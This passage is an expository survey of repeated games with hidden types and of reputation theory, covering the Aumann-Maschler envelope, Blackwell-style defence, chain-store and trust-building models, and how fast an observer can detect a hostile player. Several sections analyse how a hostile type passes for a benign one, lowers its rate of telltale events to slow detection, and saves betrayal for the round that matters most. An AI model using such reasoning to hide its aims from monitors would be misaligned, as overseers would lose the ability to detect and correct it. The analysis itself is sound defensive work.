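The beliefs also average to the prior, so the average of *u* over them cannot exceed the envelope. For two equally likely types, Renault's argument therefore shows that the informed player's average payoff over *T* rounds is at most

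cav *u*(1/2) + (largest payoff) ÷ √*T*.

In the safes game, the limit is 0.35 for 100 nights and 0.26 for 10,000. As the number of nights grows, it approaches the 1/4 that the attacker can get by ignoring its type.

The safes game also shows why leaking information slowly doesn't help the attacker for long. An attacker that tries its own safe 60% of the time on the first night raises its expected take that night from 0.25 to 0.30. But the defender's belief then moves to 0.6 or 0.4, where *u* is 0.24. If the attacker ignores its type from then on, it loses 0.01 on each later night, which cancels the gain after five nights. If it tries its own safe 51% of the time instead, it gains 0.005 and loses 0.0001 on each later night, so the gain lasts 50 nights. The gain is proportional to the bias (the excess over 50%) and the nightly loss is proportional to its square, so the bias should be smaller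 in a longer game.

With many types, the same calculation gives a weaker limit. For 100 equally likely types, it allows an average movement of about 9.9/√*T*. Neyman (2012) derives a bound in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* from the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain the observer is at the start. For *d* equally likely types, the average movement is at most √(2 ln *d*)/√*T*, or about 3.0/√*T* for 100 types. Having many possible types therefore gives the informed player only a little more to exploit in a long game.

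### What the observer can guarantee

The observer in this argument knows the informed player's strategy, but a real defender usually doesn't. The observer can still keep the informed player's payoff close to the envelope without knowing that strategy or learning the player's type.

One way is for the observer to pick a number of rounds, play a strategy that is optimal for a game of that length, then discard everything it has seen and start again. Its average loss in each block is at most the value of the shorter game, which is close to the envelope if the block is long. In the safes game, blocks of 10,000 nights limit the average loss to 0.26 per night.

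David Blackwell's work on games where each round has several payoffs at once provides a more direct method. In the safes game, the defender tracks how much a type A attacker would have taken per night on average, given the moves both sides have made so far, and how much a type B attacker would have taken. It tries to keep both averages at or below 1/4.

1. If neither account is above 1/4, the defender can guard either safe.
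2. If only type A's account is above 1/4, it guards safe 1. If only type B's is, it guards safe 2.
3. If both are above 1/4, it guards each safe with a probability proportional to the excess in the matching account.

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that the expected excess after *T* nights is at most 2/√*T*, or 0.02 after 10,000 nights, whatever the attacker does. The defender achieves the same result as an observer who knows the attacker's strategy, without ever forming a belief about the attacker's type, because its moves are adequate against both types at once.

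The two targets come from the line that touches the envelope at the prior. If 80% of attackers are type A, the targets are 0.04 for type A and 0.64 for type B, which average to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, the value of that game. A defender with the wrong prior would aim at the wrong targets, but those targets would still limit the average loss against each type. Aiming at 1/4 for both types limits the average loss to about 1/4 even if the defender doesn't know which type is more common.

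### Impatience, noise and shared interests

The theorem is about the very long run. In a shorter game the informed player can get more than the envelope, as the attacker does when it takes 1/2 in a single night. Renault shows that this advantage never grows as rounds are added. The players do not need to know exactly how long the game will last, because the same strategies are nearly optimal in every sufficiently long game. Neyman (2026) also proves in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* that games of this kind have strategies that stay close to optimal when estimates of the players' time preferences are slightly wrong.

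The observer's view of the moves matters more. If the observer sees only a signal of each move, types whose moves produce the same signals can behave differently without revealing anything. The theorem still holds once *u* allows for such behaviour. If the defender in the safes game never finds out which safe the attacker tried, the attacker can try its own safe every night, and the value rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

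If both players have private information, the infinitely repeated game may have no value. In an example by Jean-François Mertens and Zamir, one player can guarantee a payoff of only −1/4, while the other can guarantee only that this payoff won't exceed 0.

When the game is not zero-sum, the informed player may want the observer to know its type, and the two can coordinate. A typical equilibrium begins with a lottery like the one in the game with three replies. The informed player signals the result through its first few moves, and both players then follow an agreed pattern and punish any departure from it. No type can gain by sending the signals assigned to another. Renault reports that such an equilibrium always exists when the observer sees every move. If the observer's own payoffs do not depend on the type, any equilibrium payoff of infinitely patient players can also be achieved in an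 equilibrium that reveals the type completely.

Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, studies games with two types and equally, but not infinitely, patient players. The observer's payoffs again do not depend on the type, and the game must offer enough variety in payoffs. Pęski finds that when players are very patient, equilibria with a limited number of revealing rounds can approximate every equilibrium payoff. These payoffs are essentially those where both players do at least as well as they could guarantee alone and neither type wants to mimic the other.

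### Types that change

When a player's type is fixed, what an observer learns about it is valuable because it stays true. If the type changes from time to time, the observer's information goes out of date, so the player can use more of its private information.

Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, analyse a version of the safes game in which the attacker's type stays the same each night with probability *s* and otherwise switches. If *s* is 1/2, the type is in effect redrawn every night, so the attacker always tries the safe it can open, and the game's value is 1/2. For *s* between 1/2 and 2/3, the value is *s* ÷ (4*s* − 1), falling to 0.4 at *s* = 2/3. When the type never changes, the value is 1/4.

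The optimal strategy for *s* = 2/3 shows how the attacker uses the extra freedom. If the attacker has just revealed that it could open safe 1, then by the next night the defender assigns probability 2/3 to type A.

1. If the attacker can now open safe 2, it tries safe 2. If it can still open safe 1, it tries each safe half the time. It takes 1/3 on average, whichever safe the defender guards.
2. If it tries safe 1, it reveals its type again, and the next night starts from the same position.
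3. If it tries safe 2, the defender's belief goes to 1/2. The next night the attacker tries the safe it can open, takes 1/2 on average and reveals its type, which starts the cycle again.

In the long run, the defender starts three nights in five leaning towards one type and the other two with its belief at 1/2. The average take is therefore 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.4.

The same general strategy gets harder to analyse as the type becomes more stable. Bressaud and Quas prove that it remains optimal up to about *s* = 0.719 and fails at an *s* just below 0.733. Renault leaves the value of the game at *s* = 0.9 as an open question, although the rules are simple.

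In *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019) describe the general pattern when types change slowly and rounds follow each other quickly. If the informed player reveals nothing, the observer's belief drifts towards the long-run frequency of each type. The informed player lets it drift while hiding its type benefits it, and reveals some information when the belief would otherwise enter a range where hiding gives it a low payoff. It usually has to do this repeatedly, whereas one revelation is enough when the type is fixed.

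Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, proves that the informed player's value never rises as the player gives more weight to the future, if the game starts with the types at their long-run frequencies. For types that keep mixing over time, the value also approaches its long-run limit faster than the known bound for a fixed type guarantees.

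### When only the distant future counts

A player's long-run aim might be something other than a high average payoff, such as keeping the frequency of breakthroughs in a research programme above some threshold. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends part of Aumann and Maschler's theorem to all tail-measurable payoffs, which stay the same if any finite number of rounds is changed. These include long-run averages but not discounted sums.

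With such payoffs, the most the informed player can guarantee is still the concave envelope of what it could get by ignoring its type. It can still reveal everything it needs to at the start, since delay doesn't affect the payoff. But when some rounds matter more than others, the timing can greatly affect its payoff.

The observer's half of the theorem can fail. In one of Castellon Koltun and colleagues' examples, the players take turns to choose left or right, and the informed player's payoff depends on who keeps choosing left for ever:

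| Long-run behaviour | Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Observer chooses left infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Observer eventually stops, informed player chooses left infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
| Both eventually stop | 0 | 0 |

If the types are equally likely, the informed player can guarantee a payoff of 1/4, but the observer cannot keep that player's payoff below 1/2. Whatever strategy the observer fixes, the informed player can choose right for long enough to predict, almost certainly, whether the observer would go on choosing left for ever. If the observer would, the informed player keeps choosing right and gets −1 or 2, depending on its type, for an average of 1/2. If the observer would not, type 1 keeps choosing right and gets 0, while type 2 switches to left for good and gets at least 1, so the average is at least 1/2.

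An observer who knew the informed player's strategy could hold that player's payoff to about 1/4 by tracking its own belief, but no single observer strategy does this against every strategy the informed player might use. The defender in the safes game can protect itself by keeping running totals of payoffs, but the observer cannot do so here because individual rounds have no payoffs of their own.

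## Imitating another type now to gain later

An informed player who cares only about the very long run can decide at the start how much to reveal. If the game has an end, or some rounds matter more than others, the player must also decide when. The player may accept losses in early rounds by acting as another type would, then recover them later from observers who mistake it for that type. Economists call these observers' beliefs about the player its reputation. The theory of reputation grew out of a puzzle about chain stores.

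### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Reinhard Selten described a chain store with a monopoly in a series of towns. In each town in turn, a local firm decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the monopolist either gives in and shares the market or fights a price war. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, where *a* is more than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1:

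| Outcome | Entrant gets | Monopolist gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | *a* |
| Entrant comes in, monopolist gives in | *b* | 0 |
| Entrant comes in, monopolist fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

Selten showed that if the players are rational and know these payoffs, every firm enters and the monopolist never fights, even though fighting the first few entrants seems an obvious way to frighten off the rest. In the last town the monopolist has nobody left to frighten, so it gives in, and the last firm enters. In the second-last town a fight would lower the monopolist's payoff by 1 and change nothing in the last town, so it gives in there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

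Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, observes that this reasoning is intuitive for a few towns but seems more tenuous as their number grows. It also needs the strong assumption that the entrants are certain of the monopolist's payoffs, certain that the other entrants are certain, and so on.

### A small doubt about the monopolist

Kreps and Wilson add a small probability that the monopolist is strong, meaning that it gets 0 from fighting and −1 from giving in. It may have unusually low costs or enjoy fighting. A strong monopolist fights every entrant. A weak one has the payoffs in the table, but it can imitate a strong one by fighting. Each firm sees what happened in the earlier towns.

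Let *n* be the number of firms that have yet to decide, including the current one, and *p* the current probability that the monopolist is strong. In equilibrium:

- The firm stays out if *p* is above *b*ⁿ and enters if *p* is below it. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/*a*.
- A weak monopolist facing an entrant always fights if *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹. If *p* is lower, it fights just often enough for a fight to raise the firms' belief to *b*ⁿ⁻¹. It always gives in to the last entrant.

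Suppose *b* is 1/2, *a* is 2 and one monopolist in ten is strong. The table follows a monopolist that fights whenever a firm enters.

| Firms left | Belief that the monopolist is strong | What the firm does | How often a weak monopolist would fight | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/10 | Stays out | Always | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/10 | Stays out | 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/10 | Enters | 1/3 | 1/4 |
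| 2 | 1/4 | Enters half the time | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | Enters half the time | Never | 1 |

In the early towns both types would fight, so any firm that entered would lose 1/2. No firm enters, so nobody learns anything about the monopolist. With four firms left, a weak monopolist might give in, but the overall probability of a fight is still 80%, so the next firm stays out.

With three firms left, a strong monopolist always fights and a weak one fights with probability 1/3, so the probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. Entering is now worth 0.1 on average, so the first of the three firms enters. If the monopolist gives in, it reveals that it is weak, and both remaining firms enter. If it fights, the belief that it is strong rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 1/4. If the second-last firm also enters, a weak monopolist again fights with probability 1/3, and a fight raises the belief to 1/2. Each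 fight triples the odds that the monopolist is strong, from 1:9 to 1:3 and then to 1:1. If the second-last firm stays out instead, the belief remains at 1/4 and the last firm enters.

With ten towns, the first seven firms stay out, and a weak monopolist earns 14 in their towns. It expects to earn nothing in the last three. In Selten's version, it would earn 0 in total.

The prior probability that the monopolist is strong makes little difference. With *b* at 1/2 and a prior of one in a thousand, firms stay out until nine towns are left. Halving the prior adds only about one more town where firms may enter.

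Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the reputation effect can survive even if every firm knows that the monopolist is weak, provided each is unsure whether the others know. A firm may then stay out for fear that the monopolist will fight to impress the others. Milgrom and John Roberts proved this in a companion article, which also allows for a continuous range of monopolist types and gives more attention to how real industries work. Tingley and Walter quote Milgrom and Roberts's conclusion that a reputation becomes more valuable the more opportunities there are to use it.

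Patience matters too. If a weak monopolist values a payoff in the next town at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the same payoff now, it gives in to the first entrant, because even an endless run of monopoly profits would not make up for the loss from one fight. When *a* is 2, that fraction is 1/3.

### Why the entrants must stay uncertain

Suppose three firms are left and weak monopolists always give in. A fight would then prove that the monopolist was strong, and the last two firms would stay out. A weak monopolist would therefore fight, losing 1 now to earn 4 later. Now suppose weak monopolists always fight. After a fight, the next firm would still believe the chance of a strong monopolist was 1/10, so it would enter, and the monopolist would have lost 1 without deterring that firm.

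A weak monopolist must therefore fight some of the time, and it will do so only if fighting and giving in are equally good. Giving in earns it nothing from then on. Fighting costs 1, so it must bring back 1 on average. Each firm that stays out is worth 2, so the next firm must stay out half the time. That firm will randomise only if it is also indifferent, which requires it to believe, after seeing a fight, that the monopolist is strong with probability exactly 1/4.

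The same logic limits how many fights the firms will provoke. A firm enters only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most *b*. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is the old belief divided by that probability, so with *b* at 1/2 each fight at least doubles it. A belief that starts at 1/10 can double only three times without exceeding 1, so there are at most three fights, however many towns there are.

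Kreps and Wilson show that play in this equilibrium is essentially unique if fighting never makes a monopolist look weaker. But the result depends on which small doubt the model includes. They suspect that a modeller could produce almost any behaviour by choosing the unlikely types cleverly enough, and they admit that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this".

### When both sides have a reputation

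Kreps and Wilson also study a single firm that can enter repeatedly and may itself be strong, meaning that it gains from entering even if the monopolist fights. A weak firm can imitate a strong one by entering at a loss. Each side accepts losses to look strong, and the first to back down reveals that it is weak.

Suppose that each side is strong with probability 1/10, *a* and *b* are as before, and play is continuous. By Kreps and Wilson's formulas, a weak entrant backs down at once with probability 0.76. If the entrant comes in, the monopolist's belief that the entrant is strong jumps from 0.10 to 0.32. Each side then grows more convinced that the other is strong for as long as neither backs down. Any weak player has given up by the time 90% of the game has passed, so two players still fighting at that point know that they are both strong.

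A weak player on either side gains nothing on average from the fight. A weak monopolist profits only from the chance that the entrant backs down at the start, which makes its expected payoff about 68% of what it would earn with no entry. A weak entrant's expected payoff is 0. The monopolist has the advantage because winning is worth 2 to it and only 1/2 to the entrant.

Such a contest occurs only if both sides will play again. If each firm can enter only once and all the firms share the same type, the first firm would lose by bluffing and only the others would benefit. A weak first firm therefore nearly always stays out, which reveals its type.

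### Cooperating under a false reputation

Imitation can also make players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a known number of rounds, Selten's argument applies again, and rational players defect from the start.

In 1982 Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson modelled a game with a small chance that one player can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, call such a player a commitment type because it follows a fixed strategy whatever happens. The strong monopolist, by contrast, fights because its payoffs make fighting the best choice. Mailath and Samuelson note that the distinction is not clear-cut, since suitable payoffs can make a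 player always prefer the same move.

A ten-round example shows why constant defection is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. If all selfish players always defected, a player who cooperated in round 1 would lose 1 but pass for a tit-for-tat player. The other player would then cooperate from round 2 to round 9, since this is the best reply to tit-for-tat. The imitator could earn at least 2 in each of those eight rounds. Selfish players therefore have a reason to cooperate early on, but Healy writes that they "must reveal their true stripes by the final period".

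This explanation requires players to recognise each other from one round to the next. Healy points out that laboratory subjects in repeated labour markets also cooperate when they are anonymous, so individual reputations cannot fully explain cooperation in experiments.

### A hostile player that passes for a friend

The weak monopolist pretends to be more aggressive than it is, while a spy or a dishonest adviser pretends to be friendly and helps until betrayal is more advantageous. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This can sustain long relationships without binding contracts, but a hostile person can also build credibility this way and later exploit it.

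The decision to betray depends on whether the gain now is larger than the future value of being trusted. Suppose a client consults an adviser twice. Each time, a number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser sees it and sends the client a report, which may be false. The client then chooses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the squared error multiplied by that round's stakes. The prior probability that the adviser is friendly is 80%, and a friendly adviser tells the truth. A hostile one gains whatever the client loses. The client learns the true number after each round.

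In the second round a hostile adviser has no reputation left to protect. A client who is 80% sure of the adviser's friendship moves 80% of the way towards the reported number, and a lie costs the client 0.64 times the stakes. A client who knows that the adviser is hostile ignores the report and chooses 1/2, which limits the loss to 0.25 times the stakes. What a hostile adviser does in the first round depends on how the stakes compare:

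| First-round stakes ÷ second-round stakes | Hostile adviser in round 1 | Client's belief in a friend after a true report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 or less | Always tells the truth | 80% |
| 1 | Tells the truth 17% of the time | 96% |
| 1.25 or more | Always lies | 100% |

The lower threshold comes from the value of being trusted later. If both types always told the truth in round 1, the client would follow the report exactly, and a hostile adviser who lied would gain the full first-round stakes. The lie would also reduce the adviser's second-round gain from 0.64 to 0.25 times the second-round stakes, a loss of 0.39. At the upper threshold, the client expects every hostile adviser to lie in round 1. Lying then gains the adviser more in that round than telling the truth, by 0.60 times the first-round stakes. Telling the truth would convince the client that the adviser is friendly, which would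 add 0.75 times the second-round stakes in round 2. Lying is therefore at least as good if the first-round stakes are at least 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25 times the second-round stakes.

A client learns nothing from a small test of loyalty. If the first question matters much less than the second, loyal and hostile advisers both answer it truthfully. A test separates the types only if a hostile adviser is willing to fail it, so the client has to risk a substantial loss to learn anything.

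Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) apply these ideas to intelligence sources and note that, in equilibrium, sources typically build trust before exploiting it. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should use up a resource such as a double agent, and concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. A record built up when little was at stake would encourage that overconfidence. Senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment exploited this mistake by saving their first lie for the round that counted most.

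### Choosing when to stop imitating

A hostile player may be able to plan when it reveals its type. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, study this in games where two opponents steer moving objects in continuous time and are penalised for control effort. One player has two possible types, which differ in how their controls affect its movement. The other player sees the movement but not the controls, so it can identify the type only when the two types move differently.

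Milzman and Maity prove that every equilibrium of the kind they define has at most two phases. While the types hide, they move identically and the observer keeps its prior. After the revelation time, the observer knows the type, and both players play the ordinary game with nothing hidden. The informed player's best plan can then be found in three steps:

1. Solve the revealed game for each type, and average the two values using the prior.
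2. For a given revelation time, solve the hiding phase as a single game that ends with this average value. The cost of a movement is the average of what the two types would pay to make it.
3. Repeat for other revelation times and choose the one that gives the informed player the highest average payoff.

The example is a chase lasting 10 units of time. The pursuer starts at the point (0, 0) and the evader at (1, 10), and the evader wants to be as far from the pursuer as possible at the end. One type of evader is 1.5 times as effective along the first axis as along the second, and the other is the reverse. The pursuer considers them equally likely. During the chase, the pursuer's effectiveness falls from about 1.0 to 0.2 while the evader's rises from about 0.15 to 0.8, with both changes centred on time 5.

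Hiding wastes effort, because to match the other type along that type's better axis, an evader needs controls 1.5 times as large, which take 2.25 times as much effort. But hiding keeps the pursuer from exploiting the evader's type while the pursuer is at its strongest. Milzman and Maity tried four versions, in which the change in effectiveness ranged from gradual to sharp. In all four, the evader did best by hiding for part of the chase and then revealing its type. As the change became sharper, the best time to reveal moved closer to 5 and the gain from hiding grew.

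In this equilibrium, the evader chooses a plan for both types before it knows which it will be, and the plan maximises its average payoff. Once it learns its type, it may prefer to stop pooling early. The two types in the example need not benefit equally from hiding, because the evader starts much further from the pursuer along one axis than along the other. Milzman and Maity leave this problem to future work. Their result shows what an evader could gain if it were bound to its plan, whereas Kreps and Wilson's weak monopolist never wants to abandon its strategy.

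Milzman and Maity's evader also cannot randomise between hiding and revealing, so the pursuer always either holds its prior belief or is certain. A randomising evader might do better than the best plan they found, as the informed player did in the game with three replies.

### Reputation in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game. A borrower met eight lenders in turn, each of whom could see the borrower's record. If a lender made a loan, the borrower either repaid it or defaulted. Some borrowers were honest types, whose payoffs made repaying the best choice. Schmidt gives the other payoffs for the sessions in which a third of borrowers were honest:

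| Outcome | Lender gets | Ordinary borrower gets |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Default | −100 | 150 |

With these payoffs, ordinary borrowers should repay every loan in the first three rounds, default about one time in five in round 4, and default more often after that. From round 5 on, lenders should lend about 64% of the time to a borrower who has just repaid. This makes repaying just worthwhile, because the borrower gives up 90 for a 64% chance of gaining 140 in the next round.

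After many repetitions, play roughly followed this pattern, except that ordinary borrowers repaid for longer and more often than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders brought a "homemade" prior to the experiment, expecting about 17% of ordinary borrowers to behave honestly anyway. In the sessions described above, this would raise lenders' initial belief that a borrower would behave honestly from 33% to 44% and delay the first defaults from round 4 to round 5. The same figure also fitted sessions in which 10% of borrowers were honest types and sessions with none. But Schmidt points out that each estimate used only a small part of the data, from the round in which defaults became common.

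Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, obtained similar results with the same payoffs, although their borrowers faced a single lender for six rounds. They then reduced what ordinary borrowers gained by defaulting. In theory, this should leave the borrowers' behaviour unchanged and make lenders lend less often, because borrowers need a smaller reward to resist a weaker temptation. As in the visitor example, each side's payoffs determine the other side's probabilities. Both predictions failed. Behaviour responded to the new payoffs, but not in the predicted direction, and a homemade prior could not explain the response.

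Schmidt re-estimated the homemade prior from both experiments, using every round of the later games and allowing for random errors. The estimates differ widely:

| Sessions | Estimated homemade prior |
|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt, no honest types | 20% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 10% honest types | 19% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 33% honest types | 7% |
| Ochs and Neral, original payoffs | 6% |
| Ochs and Neral, smaller gain from default | 30% |

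Players do seem to have built reputations in some form. Schmidt could reject the standard equilibrium in 14 of 15 individual sessions, but in 11 of them could not reject the version with a homemade prior. Models with an inflated prior also fitted much better than one in which people ignored the past and chose each move with a fixed probability. But a prior estimated in one experiment would not have predicted behaviour in the next, so it describes the departures from the theory more than it explains them.

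Lenders also sometimes lent to borrowers who had defaulted, although in the standard equilibrium one default proves that a borrower is not honest. Schmidt built a model in which everyone knows that some moves are mistakes, so a reputation can survive a bad move. In an example based on the sessions with 33% honest types, a default in the first round lowers the lenders' belief that the borrower is honest from 44% to about 26%, and the next lender still intends to lend 29% of the time. However, models in which lenders did not allow for mistakes fitted those sessions better.

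In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store game itself, with one monopolist facing a series of different entrants over eight rounds. Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists and Selten's argument implies that nobody should fight. Jung and colleagues also rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions and found important departures from more general models of the same kind. According to Schmidt, homemade priors like Camerer and Weigelt's would not explain these departures.

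Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that such a simple choice of strategies severely limits what the experiment can show about real markets. In a classroom version of an earlier experiment with several markets, established firms only sometimes gained a monopoly. Bruttel and Glöckner conclude that no experimental design yet produces predatory pricing reliably.

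## What a long record of behaviour can and cannot identify

The borrowers and monopolists in these experiments played at most eight rounds. A record of thousands of rounds gives an observer far more evidence, but how much that helps depends on whether the observer is trying to predict the player's next move or identify the player's type.

An observer can predict a player's moves correctly without learning the player's type. Suppose the observer plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner who either always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat. If the observer always cooperates, both types of partner do too. The observer predicts every move correctly, yet after a million rounds it knows no more than at the start about whether its partner would retaliate if the observer defected.

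An observer who knows how each type plays will eventually predict well, either because the types behave differently and the record reveals which one the observer faces, or because they behave alike and the forecast does not depend on the type.

### How fast evidence builds up

Suppose a telltale event occurs in 10% of rounds if a player is hostile and in 5% if the player is benign. By Bayes' rule, each occurrence doubles the odds that the player is hostile, and each round without one lowers them by about 5%. With logarithms, the observer can add up these effects instead of multiplying them. If the player is in fact hostile, an average round adds

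0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) = 0.02065

to the log odds. This average is an example of relative entropy. For a true distribution *p* and another distribution *q*,

relative entropy = the sum over all outcomes of *p*(outcome) × ln(*p*(outcome) ÷ *q*(outcome)).

The relative entropy of *p* with respect to *q* is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Mailath and Samuelson describe it as the expected error of an observer who forecasts with *q* when the true distribution is *p*.

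Suppose the observer starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the player is hostile and wants to reach 99 to 1. The odds must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, whose natural logarithm is 9.19. Dividing 9.19 by the relative entropy gives the number of rounds needed at the average rate.

| Event rate if hostile | Event rate if benign | Relative entropy per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.02065 | about 445 |
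| 7.5% | 5% | 0.00574 | about 1,600 |
| 6% | 5% | 0.00099 | about 9,260 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | no number is enough |

A hostile player that cuts its rate of telltale events from 10% to 6% gives up two fifths of what those events earn it, but the observer needs 21 times as many rounds to tell the types apart. When the gap between the types' rates is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed.

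About one time in six, a hostile player with a 10% rate will by chance produce so few telltale events in 445 rounds that the observer still thinks the player is more likely to be benign.

Predicting the next round is much easier than identifying the player's type. An observer who cannot tell whether a player takes an action 5% or 6% of the time can still predict the probability of that action in the next round to within one percentage point. Types that are harder to tell apart give more similar forecasts for the next round, although they may act very differently later.

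### A limit on surprises

In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine used this link between surprise and learning to show how much a patient player can gain from imitation. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the result with a firm that sells to a new customer in each round. The firm chooses how much effort to make, and the customer chooses between a customised and a standard product.

| Firm's effort | Customer's choice | Firm gets | Customer gets |
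|---|---|---|---|
| High | customised | 2 | 3 |
| High | standard | 0 | 2 |
| Low | customised | 3 | 0 |
| Low | standard | 1 | 1 |

Customers choose the customised product if they think high effort is more likely than not. In a single round, the firm always does better with low effort, so customers expect low effort and buy the standard product.

Suppose customers can see the firm's past effort and think there is a 1% chance that it is a commitment type, which always makes high effort. Suppose also that the firm is actually an ordinary one that imitates this type in every round. The argument that limited the number of fights in the chain-store game applies here. High effort never lowers the customers' belief in the commitment type, and it more than doubles that belief if they had given high effort a probability under 1/2. A belief that starts at 1% can double at most six times before it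 would exceed 100%, so customers can give high effort a probability under 1/2 in at most six rounds, however long the game lasts. With a prior of one in a million, the limit would be 19 rounds.

The imitator therefore sells the standard product at most six times. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, its average payoff is at least 1.88, even if all six sales come at the beginning. An ordinary firm could always imitate, so no equilibrium gives it less. If it could make a Stackelberg commitment to high effort, it would get 2. Fudenberg and Levine showed that when others have a small doubt about a player's type, a sufficiently patient player can do almost as well as it could with such a commitment.

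These customers have learned to expect high effort, but they may have learned nothing about the firm's type. If they expect ordinary firms to exert high effort too, they can go on believing that this firm is 99% likely to be ordinary.

Fudenberg and Levine later extended the result to noisy observations. Mailath and Samuelson present a simpler proof by Olivier Gossner, which uses relative entropy:

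1. If the observer gives the player's true strategy a prior probability of *ε*, it gives every possible record at least *ε* times that record's true probability. The relative entropy for the whole record is therefore at most −ln *ε*.
2. That total is the sum of the expected forecasting errors in each round, given the record so far.
3. Over the whole game, the expected errors therefore add up to at most −ln *ε*.

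For a prior of 1%, the limit is 4.6. If customers see the firm's effort, each round in which they thought high effort less likely than low uses up more than ln 2, or 0.69, so there can again be at most six such rounds. Customers may instead see only whether the product turned out well, which happens two thirds of the time after high effort and one third after low effort. Each round in which they think high effort no more likely than low then uses up at least 0.057, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 81. Imitation takes longer to become profitable in this case, but a patient firm can still profit from it.

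Gossner's limit applies to any type the observer considers possible, including a hostile one. A defender who gives the hostile type a 1% prior and knows how each type plays will predict a hostile player almost perfectly in all but a limited number of rounds. But the limit does not determine when the errors occur. A hostile player might behave exactly like a benign one for 9,999 rounds and then attack. The defender would predict every round perfectly until the last, then give the attack a probability of 1%, and that single error would account for the entire limit of 4.6.

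The observer must also see something that depends on the player's behaviour. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, customers first decide whether to buy, and those who do not buy learn nothing about the firm's effort. Customers may then refuse to buy for ever, even though they think the firm might be a commitment type. Similarly, a defender who blocks every ordinary request never learns what the visitors would have done if trusted.

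### Why a false reputation wears out

A firm can profit from imitation at first and still lose its reputation in the end. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under imperfect monitoring, observers almost surely come to recognise an ordinary player that has been imitating a commitment type. They assume the following:

- Every signal is possible after every action, so no single signal proves anything.
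- Given enough rounds, the frequencies of the signals reveal any fixed way of playing.
- Observers have only one best reply to the commitment type's behaviour, and an ordinary player facing that reply would do better in the current round by behaving differently.

The player's type is also fixed, and observers see all the past signals. If the player is ordinary, the observers' belief in the commitment type then goes to zero in every Nash equilibrium. For the firm that makes high effort, the proof runs roughly as follows:

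1. The customers' belief must eventually settle down, because a probability cannot keep moving by large amounts.
2. Suppose it settles above zero although the firm is ordinary. New signals then no longer separate the types, so customers must expect an ordinary firm to make high effort, as the commitment type does.
3. They therefore keep buying the customised product, whatever the latest signal.
4. The firm works this out, because it can follow the customers' beliefs.
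5. One round of low effort would now earn it 3 instead of 2 and have almost no effect on later sales. It therefore makes low effort, which contradicts what customers expect in step 2.

Each lapse does the firm little harm because one bad product could be bad luck, but the lapses add up in the record. If customers could see effort directly, a single lapse would expose the firm and could lose it their trust for good, so it might imitate the commitment type for ever. The theorem still applies when effort is visible if the commitment type randomises, for example by making high effort three quarters of the time, because one lapse no longer proves that the firm is ordinary.

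The theorem is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, though the two seem to conflict. In the version with noisy product quality, a firm known to be ordinary makes low effort in every round and earns 1. Mailath and Samuelson report that if customers have any doubt about its type, a sufficiently patient firm can expect an average of at least 1.75. Yet in some equilibria with such payoffs, the firm almost certainly ends up making low effort for ever. The average includes the profitable early rounds, and the switch to permanent low effort may come so late that it hardly affects the firm's payoff.

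*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the theorem to a single long-lived observer whose beliefs the player cannot see. It also proves that false reputations disappear at a uniform rate across the equilibria of a given game. No equilibrium can therefore delay discovery indefinitely, but a defender cannot use this result to work out how many rounds to wait.

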